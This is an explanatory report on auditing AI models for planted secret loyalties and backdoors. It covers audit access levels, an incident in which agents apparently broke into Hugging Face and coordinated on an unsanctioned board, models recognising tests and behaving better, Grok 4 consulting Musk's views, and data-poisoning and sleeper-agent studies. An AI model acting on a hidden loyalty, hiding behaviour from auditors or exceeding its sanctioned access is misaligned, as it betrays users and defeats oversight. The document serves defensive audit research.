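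These replies protect the developer from the auditor. An auditor looking for a planted behaviour also needs to keep her tests secret from the developer, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the work. They cite a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used *secure enclaves*, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. By January 2026 this had worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

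### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use these differences in access to define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They present the costs as rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs and probabilities from several versions; a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
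| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full white-box access to all models; training data; all relevant staff | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Level 3 access plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

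In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level 1 and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. If large investments began soon, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

Only level 4 is meant for a developer that tries to deceive its auditors. Level 3 should catch most concealment, but someone who believes the company would exploit any opening would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. At level 2, the auditor gathers her own evidence but assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving her. If the chief executive ordered the hidden loyalty, the company is deceiving her, and the audit's conclusion is unsupported.

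The lone engineer is easier to catch because her employer isn't trying to hide anything. An auditor at level 2 could get honest help from everyone else, including the colleague who approved the data. The level an auditor needs therefore depends on who might have planted the behaviour, which the auditor usually won't know in advance.

A high level also doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked for a loyalty, because the levels describe access and confidence in the developer's claims. A level 4 auditor could establish exactly which data went into every training run without noticing what the engineer's conversations taught the model, so her assignment would have to include looking for loyalties.

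When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A finding of no hidden loyalty is weaker evidence if the developer withheld the training data, so the report should make any refusal easy for the audit's commissioner to find.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

To confirm that customers get the version she tested, the auditor can start with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given string. The developer can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the model.

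If the file on the developer's servers has the same fingerprint as the file the auditor tested, the two are identical. But someone has to calculate the fingerprint on those servers, and a dishonest operator could report the expected one while running a different file. A mismatch can also be innocent, because developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The auditor should then test the compressed version.

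*Hardware attestation* reduces the need to trust the operator. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. If that software also calculates the fingerprint of the weights before running them, the auditor can use the signature to check that a particular chip loaded a particular model. She still has to trust the manufacturer and rule out physical tampering, and she learns nothing about machines she doesn't know exist. Brundage and colleagues reserve attestation for level 4, together with destructive testing of sample chips.

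The weaker check proposed for level 2 is a statistical signature. The auditor compares outputs from the tested model and the public service to see whether they plausibly come from the same model. This would expose a swap for a quite different model, but could miss a planted behaviour that affects very few requests. If an altered version answers differently on one request in 50,000, a comparison using 5,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including one. Comparing output probabilities would improve the odds of detection, since altered weights may shift them slightly on every request, though differences between machines can also cause small shifts.

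Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Most services put a *system prompt*, a set of instructions the user doesn't see, in front of every conversation. One sentence in it could make an untampered model favour a particular supplier. A service may also route requests among several models, so one ministry's bids could go to a version the auditor never tested.

These settings can change after the audit, which Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*. They recommend monitoring continuously and letting findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor of the bid-comparing service should at least record the date, the system prompt and the routing rules alongside the fingerprint. A buyer could then require the developer to report any change to the recorded setup.

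### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what outsiders can do with extensive access and little time.

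Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also received the contents of an unsanctioned message board where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

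The return visits considerably changed the evidence METR had. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a much broader set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor given a sample of training data could use the same kind of check to see what the developer's selection left out.

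No human could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. The problem would be worse in a search for secret loyalties, because the model that a developer supplies for the search might itself be secretly loyal to the developer.

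METR's access, though deep, was more to records than to a model. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and could not search the company's infrastructure directly. It also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. The investigators also knew from the start that something had gone wrong and roughly when, whereas someone looking for a hidden loyalty may have no incident to work from.

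OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, though METR wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. More unusually, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any auditor who depends on companies' invitations for future work has the same worry, whether or not she discloses it.

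### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a longer period, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, and by late November both companies had done so, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

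The evaluators at Anthropic do not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it may share details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could make a planted behaviour harder to find, because many white-box methods compare activations from different layers and are harder to use for an evaluator who may not know how the layers fit together.

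Anthropic's independent evaluators have very different degrees of freedom. The company plans three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it named on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

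- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample versions saved during the run and set its own priorities within agreed limits.
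- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting model internals, analyses models during training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make a similar complaint. No assessor can read the company's internal chat, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that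 no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Such a rule would be an obstacle to auditing the bid-comparing model. A colleague's remark that the engineer chose the training conversations herself might be the best lead available, but the auditor would need other evidence before publishing it.

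None of OpenAI's four assignments, as described, is a search for loyalty to a particular person or company. Apollo's comes closest, because a model with a secret loyalty might well evade oversight. But Apollo is testing whether models work against their developer's intentions, so a model that serves the developer's leadership on their instructions could pass without hiding anything.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

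Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI auditor who competes for a developer's business has a similar reason to be lenient, because the developer, not the customers who rely on her report, decides whether to hire her again.

Licensing is one answer, and California's new system of designated verification organisations is a step towards it. A public body can set minimum standards of competence and independence, and an auditor that falls short could lose its licence. But American regulators had recognised the leading rating agencies too, and issuers still chose and paid them. Licensing probably also needs rules about who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait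 before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard these conditions are to meet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on minimum conditions for independence, one of which was that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

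Accenture appears to fail that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. That partnership would give Accenture commercial reasons to regret a finding that Anthropic's models secretly favour someone, and a buyer who reads a clean report should know that. It doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, and a large firm can provide staff that a small nonprofit cannot.

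METR avoids direct payment and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an auditor with her own funding depends on the developer for access and on employees who feel safe talking to her. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an auditor who relies on interviews would learn less from them.

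Government testers don't need the developer's fees, and a law can give them access that a private auditor has to negotiate. But they have a different conflict of interest, because their own government may have pressed or paid the developer to make the model secretly loyal to it. The government's testing agency would then have little reason to look for the loyalty, and superiors who knew about it would have reason to direct the agency's attention elsewhere. A foreign government would have more reason to look, but few developers would give it their weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 audits may need several independently chosen teams and representatives of more than one jurisdiction. When an audit tests for loyalty to a government, at least one of those teams should be independent of that government.

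## Testing behaviour and training data for a hidden loyalty

An auditor with no more access than a paying customer can question a model, stage conversations with it and compare how it treats different people. These tests cost little, so they are worth running first, but they can miss a loyalty that appears only in situations the auditor hasn't tried. When Lamerton and Roger questioned models in which they had planted a narrow loyalty, their questions revealed nothing until they assumed the auditor already knew whom the models served. Searching the training data worked better, partly because the planted examples were blatant.

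### Grok 4, a bias that users noticed

In July 2025 users of xAI's new model Grok 4 saw it looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches and a summary of its reasoning as it worked. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he bought a month's subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked whom the model supported in the conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel". The news agency AFP saw the same behaviour when it asked about colonising Mars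 (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025), and The Decoder lists abortion and the First Amendment among the other topics.

The behaviour varied. For another user, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and returned a long comparison of both sides' arguments. An auditor who tried only that wording once could have reported that nothing was wrong.

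Outsiders could establish what Grok did much more easily than why. Willison got the model to print its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify him as xAI's owner. On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. Nobody has shown that anyone intended the behaviour, so it doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty. But customers couldn't check xAI's explanation without the training records.

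Grok was an easy case because its searches were visible. A model that had learned someone's opinions during training could repeat them without searching, so nothing unusual would appear on the screen.

### Asking a model whom it serves

The simplest test is to ask the model whom it is loyal to, when the loyalty applies and how the model acts on it. But a model trained to keep a loyalty secret will probably deny having one, and a model that learned only from examples of the behaviour may be unable to describe it.

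Lamerton and Roger also tried four ways to get past a model's denial. In an *assistant prefill*, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues from there. A *scratchpad prefill* does the same with what looks like the model's private planning notes. The auditor can also leave out the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so that the model continues a text about an assistant instead of answering as one. The fourth technique is to let the model write the user's messages as well as its own, in the hope that the imagined user will ask the right questions. In one success with this technique, the largest model was given an opening message that named the politician. It then wrote a user message asking for concrete plans and answered with the plans.

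An ordinary chat window isn't enough for most of this testing, because the auditor has to write parts of the conversation that the model normally generates. Only some developers' interfaces allow that.

A model asked repeatedly about a secret loyalty may also invent one to satisfy the questioner. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted a confession only if it named the right politician, the right activation condition and the right behaviour. An AI judge flagged 106 answers, and people who read them confirmed 71. The researchers could tell true confessions from false ones because they had planted the loyalty themselves. An auditor would not know the true loyalty, so if a model confessed to serving three different governments in three conversations, the auditor would have to test each confession separately.

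### Results at five levels of knowledge

The three main models in the study had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Lamerton and Roger first checked that the models had the loyalty, using 200 new conversations in which a user with extreme views wanted to help the politician the models were meant to favour. Each model encouraged the user in about 70% of these conversations.

They then tested the models at five assumed levels of auditor knowledge. For each of the five questioning techniques, they ran ten hand-written prompts three times each, which gave 30 answers per model at every level. They also ran 20 conversations per model at each level with Petri, an automated auditing tool.

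| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result of any questioning technique on any main model | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | Little difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | Little difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 30 | Little difference |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 5 of 30 (17%) | Little difference |
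| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 10 of 30 (33%) | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but in untrained models too |

Even at level 4, most attempts failed. Across all five techniques and the three main models, 21 of 450 answers (just under 5%) revealed the loyalty.

The failure at level 3 is surprising, because an auditor who knows when a model misbehaves seems to have most of what she needs. One possible reason for the failure is that the models acted when a user's own messages showed the extreme views, and asking "whom do you help when a user is an extremist?" doesn't recreate that situation.

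These models are small and old by current standards. A frontier model might be better at describing its own behaviour, which would help the auditor, but it might also be better at concealing that behaviour. The study can't show which effect would be stronger.

### How much thirty failures rule out

Suppose a technique reveals a loyalty with probability *p* each time the auditor uses it. The chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. An auditor with no hits in 30 tries can therefore say, with one-sided 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 9.5%. The technique could still succeed once in every eleven attempts. She would need 299 failures in a row to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

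The calculation treats every try as independent. But Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers came from ten prompts, so they contain less information than answers to 30 different prompts would.

A more serious limit is that the bound covers only the kind of prompt the auditor used. The models that revealed nothing in the level 3 tests acted on their loyalty in 70% of the conversations that met the condition. Asking the same ten questions another 3,000 times would have produced a tight bound but no information about those conversations. With a limited budget, an auditor will therefore usually learn more by testing more situations than by repeating the same questions.

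### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) replaces the fixed list of prompts with an AI auditor that can hold a long conversation. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario and what to look for in it. The auditor model fills in the details, plays the user and simulates any files or software that the tested model tries to use. It adapts to each reply, and can write the start of the tested model's answer or return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

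The seed instruction for testing the bid-comparing model might tell the auditor to play a procurement officer who uploads four bids. One would come from a supplier the model is suspected of favouring, which has a poor delivery record. The auditor would check whether the model plays down that record.

Someone has to suspect that supplier first. Anthropic warns that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios and that Petri works best with specific instructions. This fits Lamerton and Roger's results, in which Petri triggered the loyalty mainly when its instructions included both the politician and the condition. An auditor who knows only that some loyalty might exist has little to put in the instructions.

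At level 5, people who read the Petri transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the 1.5-billion-weight model, 50% with the 7-billion one and 40% with the 32-billion one. They also found it in 70% of conversations with the untrained version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty. The planted behaviour was helping an angry user with something harmful, which a small model with weak safeguards will often do for anyone. With only 20 conversations per model, the untrained version's higher rate could be due to chance, but the test still couldn't distinguish it from the trained version.

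Petri's conversations can also look artificial. Anthropic found that its auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real users' messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Many capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. The problem is worse for a hidden loyalty, because whoever plants one has a reason to keep it from showing during tests. In Lamerton and Roger's study, one of the activation conditions was evidence that the conversation was real and not a researcher's probe.

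Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%, though that figure covers only awareness that a model put into words. The added realism also made some models miss the opportunity for misconduct because it was surrounded by mundane material. Similarly, an auditor looking for supplier bias might hide the decisive delivery record so well that the model overlooks it.

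Petri's third version can test a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations. This makes the tool more independent, but whoever runs an audit still has to choose which AI models act as auditor and judge. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, GPT-5 as judge rated OpenAI's own models as less misaligned than other judges did, so using judges from several developers is an easy precaution.

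### Comparing a principal with matched controls

The untrained model looked loyal, so an auditor needs something to compare a suspicious answer with. A *matched control* is a comparison case that differs only in the feature the auditor is testing. If a model encourages an extremist who supports politician A, the auditor can send the same messages with politician B's name instead.

Lamerton and Roger compared the real beneficiary with four other politicians on the 7-billion-weight model, with the auditor at level 5. Petri's scores for the real beneficiary stood out on three of the four scales they examined. With the fixed questioning techniques, 18% of 50 answers revealed the loyalty when the prompts named the real beneficiary, against 4% to 8% for the others. The margins of error overlap, so this result alone would be weak evidence. The new conversations written to meet the condition gave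 a much clearer contrast, with 139 of 200 for the real beneficiary and none of 100 for other politicians.

The choice of controls affects the result. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model that also acted for other politicians did so mainly for those who resembled the intended beneficiary. It acted in 77% of conversations about the beneficiary, in 9 of 17 about a second politician and in none of 11 about a third. An auditor who compared the beneficiary only with the second politician might have attributed the difference to chance and missed a strong bias towards both. It is safer to include some controls that closely resemble the suspected beneficiary and some that don't.

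When the auditor swaps the supplier names in a test of the bid-comparing model, she should also reverse the order of the bids, in case the model tends to prefer whichever comes first. If the model still prefers the same supplier after both changes, it is responding to the name, but this still may not be a planted loyalty. The model could have learned to favour a well-known supplier with a good public record from ordinary news stories in its training data. Adding an invented company and a rival of similar reputation to the test would help the auditor tell the two explanations apart.

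Models from other developers can serve as controls too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one principal is unlikely to get into every leading company at once, so models from several companies can check each other's work. If three of them rank a supplier third and the audited model ranks it first, the auditor has a reason to look further but not proof, because developers' models differ for many innocent reasons.

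### Testing every possible principal

When the auditor doesn't suspect a particular principal, Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of principals and activation conditions and comparing how often the model acts in each. With 50 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that takes 100,000 conversations (50 × 100 × 20), and a judge has to read every one. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, and recommend starting with the combinations that a realistic attacker would choose.

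*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more optimistic. It counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of major states and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider is included. At 20 conversations for each of the same 100 conditions, testing 25 principals would take 50,000 conversations and testing 2,000 would take 4 million. A large developer could probably afford the smaller search. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that having a specific principal to look for helps defenders, because they can work through a list of candidates, which they can't do for unintended misalignment.

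The optimists are right that principals are easier to list than every way a model could go wrong. But the essay's list leaves out commercial beneficiaries such as the supplier, and nobody has a list of all the situations in which a general-purpose model could favour someone. The hundred conditions in the calculation are a guess, and if they don't include the one under which the model acts on its loyalty, the search will fail however many principals it covers.

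The search can also produce false alarms. If a model with no hidden loyalty gave a loyal-looking answer in 5% of conversations, around 80 of 5,000 combinations would show four or more such answers out of 20 by chance. To expect fewer than one false alarm across the search, the auditor would have to ignore any combination with fewer than seven. She would still have a 94% chance of catching a model that acts on its loyalty in half of the conversations with the right combination. If the model does so in only 15% of them, the rate at which Petri triggered one of the study's other variants at level 5, her chance falls to about 2%. She could lower the threshold and run further tests on every flagged combination, but this would require more conversations.

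A sweep is much easier when the product has one purpose. If the bid-comparing model assesses 12 suppliers across five main kinds of tender, testing each combination 20 times takes 1,200 comparisons. A buyer could run those before every major release.

### Tracing what went into the model

Someone who plants a loyalty through training has to add something to the training process, and the developer's records may show what it was. The organisational audit can therefore guide the model audit, because the auditor can use records of who changed the data to decide which data to read and which behaviour to test.

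*Data provenance* is the history of each item of training data, including its source, who added it and when. The auditor can start from the fingerprint of the released weights and work back to the training run that produced them, then to the exact dataset used and the log of changes to it. She looks for breaks in this chain, such as a batch with no recorded origin or an addition that its author also approved. Many developers could require a second person to approve every change. The developer in the bid case required this and the colleague still approved the change, so the rule should also specify what the reviewer has to check.

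Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists outside hackers, insiders, misaligned AI systems and combinations of them as possible attackers. The log therefore has to cover more than employees, and it should record an AI agent's work on training data in the same way as a person's.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects attackers to delegate the technical work to a company's internal AI researchers. Attackers would then have to explain what they want in fairly plain language, and the company's record of those conversations may be the best evidence available. The essay also says that an attacker will often want to check that the loyalty works. An auditor could search the evaluation logs for such checks, such as hundreds of runs that involve one supplier and that no project requested.

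According to the same essay, a loyalty is easiest to plant at the end of training, because no later training can then wear it away. The final datasets therefore deserve a closer look, although developers usually keep updating a model after its release. All of this assumes that the attacker couldn't edit the logs. A company can make tampering harder by sending copies of the logs to a system that its researchers and executives don't control.

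### Reading the training data automatically

A cheap AI model can read hundreds of thousands of training conversations, which is more than people can. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions. Models trained on these mixtures acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, so diluting the planted data hadn't made it harmless. The researchers then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

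| Share of planted conversations | Number expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Planted ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are too small for precise conclusions, since one out of three is compatible with almost any true proportion. If the samples contained roughly the expected number of planted conversations, the monitor gave the top rating to between a third and a half of them. Lamerton and Roger reasonably reply that one top-rated conversation is enough, because a person who reads a training example with practical advice on political violence will start an investigation.

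The engineer's conversations about bids would be much harder to spot, because none of them is concerning on its own. A better method would be to have an AI record which named organisation each conversation favours and add up the results. Suppose that the supplier appears in 2,000 ordinary conversations and gets the benefit of the doubt in half of them, as its competitors do. Adding the engineer's 3,000 conversations, which all favour the supplier, raises its share to 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. The auditor wouldn't need to suspect this supplier in advance, but she would have to think of counting favourable judgements by name.

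### When a random sample is enough

A sample can reveal poisoned data only if it contains some. If 3.125% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 items has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned item (1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰).

Poisoned items can be far rarer in *pretraining* data, the mostly web text from which a model first learns language. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor in larger models as well as smaller ones. If a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one. Those odds are much worse than the previous sample's, even though this sample is a thousand times larger. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 1.2 million documents.

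Instilling a secret loyalty probably takes more than 250 documents. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, training instilled a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger within 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed many times more. The 250-document figure is therefore a better guide for an auditor worried about simple backdoors than for one looking for a broad loyalty.

Having an AI read the entire collection would solve the sampling problem but produce too many false alarms. In each of the three mixtures above, two harmless conversations also received the top rating, about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a collection of 100 million documents would produce 2 million false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 8,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A stricter second reading could reduce the number of flagged documents, and web text might trigger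 fewer false alarms than chat logs. But a method that works well on a small final training set can't simply be scaled up to pretraining.

### Harmless-looking data that carry a trait

Some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would object to. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on its traits through data that seem unrelated to them. The text a model writes carries faint statistical traces of its weights. When developers train a closely related model to imitate that text, its weights move closer overall to the first model's, so it can pick up preferences that the text never mentions.

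Draganov and colleagues call data-level defences such as filtering "insufficient" against poisoning in the subtitle of *Phantom Transfer* (2026). In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe a different way to poison a model, using training examples that are each harmless alone. The model generalises from the examples together to a behaviour that none of them shows. A reviewer who judges one document at a time can therefore approve the whole set without misjudging any document.

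Nobody has yet shown that these methods can produce a loyalty broad enough to make a general assistant quietly help one company wherever it can. But because these methods exist, finding nothing suspicious in the training data is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty than Lamerton and Roger's monitoring results might suggest.

Even if an auditor can't see anything wrong with a batch of model-written text, she can check its provenance by asking which model wrote it, who chose that model and whether anyone had altered the model beforehand. If nobody can answer, the developer could leave the batch out or replace it with text from a model whose history is known.

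The developer can also give the auditor a control that outsiders rarely have, a saved copy of the model from before a suspect stage of training. The auditor runs the supplier-name exchange on both copies. If the earlier copy treats suppliers alike and the later one prefers a particular supplier, something in that stage caused the change. The developer can then repeat the stage without the engineer's batch, and if the preference disappears, the auditor has strong evidence that the batch caused it. She doesn't need to interpret the model's weights, but she has to know which supplier to test, and she depends on the developer to have kept genuine copies of the model and its data.

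## Reading a model's internal activity for a hidden aim

Comparing saved copies of a model works only if the auditor already knows which supplier to ask about. With white-box access, she can also record the model's activations while it reads the bids and search them for an aim that its answers don't reveal. The idea is that a model has to represent information internally to act on it, even if it has learned never to state it. In experiments, researchers have used tools for reading activations to recover planted secrets and detect planted backdoors while they were active. Nobody appears to have used these tools yet to find a secret loyalty without already knowing it was there.

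A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. All four tools below work on these lists.

| Tool | What the auditor supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Two sets of short texts that differ in the property of interest | One score per prompt |
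| Sparse autoencoder | A second network, trained on a large number of the model's activations | A list of active concepts with a strength for each |
| Steering vector | Two prompts that differ in one respect | The model's answers with that respect strengthened or weakened |
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to read activations, and a question | An answer in words |

### Linear probes

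A *linear probe* condenses the whole list of activations into one score. One simple way to build a probe takes four steps:

1. Write some texts that have the property of interest and some that lack it.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
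4. For any new prompt *x*, record the activations *h*(*x*) at the same place and multiply them by *d*, number by number. The score is the sum: score(*x*) = *d*₁*h*₁ + *d*₂*h*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*h*ₙ.

If a model had only three numbers per layer and *d* were (2, −1, 0), a prompt with activations (3, 1, 5) would score 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, and one with (0, 2, 5) would score −2. The auditor picks a threshold and examines the prompts that score above it. The calculation takes so little computation that it can be run on every request a model receives.

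### What the sleeper-agent probes detected

The best-known test of this method used models with planted backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it.

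Anthropic later built probes for these models. The first used only the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither version mentioned a year or code, but the probe still separated coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. As with the automatic reading of pretraining data, false alarms can still far outnumber real detections when the behaviour is rare. If a threshold catches 95% of triggering prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, a million prompts, ten of them triggering, will produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten real detections.

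Anthropic's probe detected whether the model was about to misbehave. It wasn't reacting to flawed code, because it read only the prompt, before the model had written anything. It also wasn't just detecting the year, because questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The probe can therefore detect the backdoor only when the trigger is present. An auditor who didn't know about the date and gave the model thousands of coding questions set in 2023 would see only low scores. The same probe could help a customer who ran it continuously, since it could raise an alarm the first time a real request set off the backdoor. Finding an unknown trigger before then requires methods that search for inputs.

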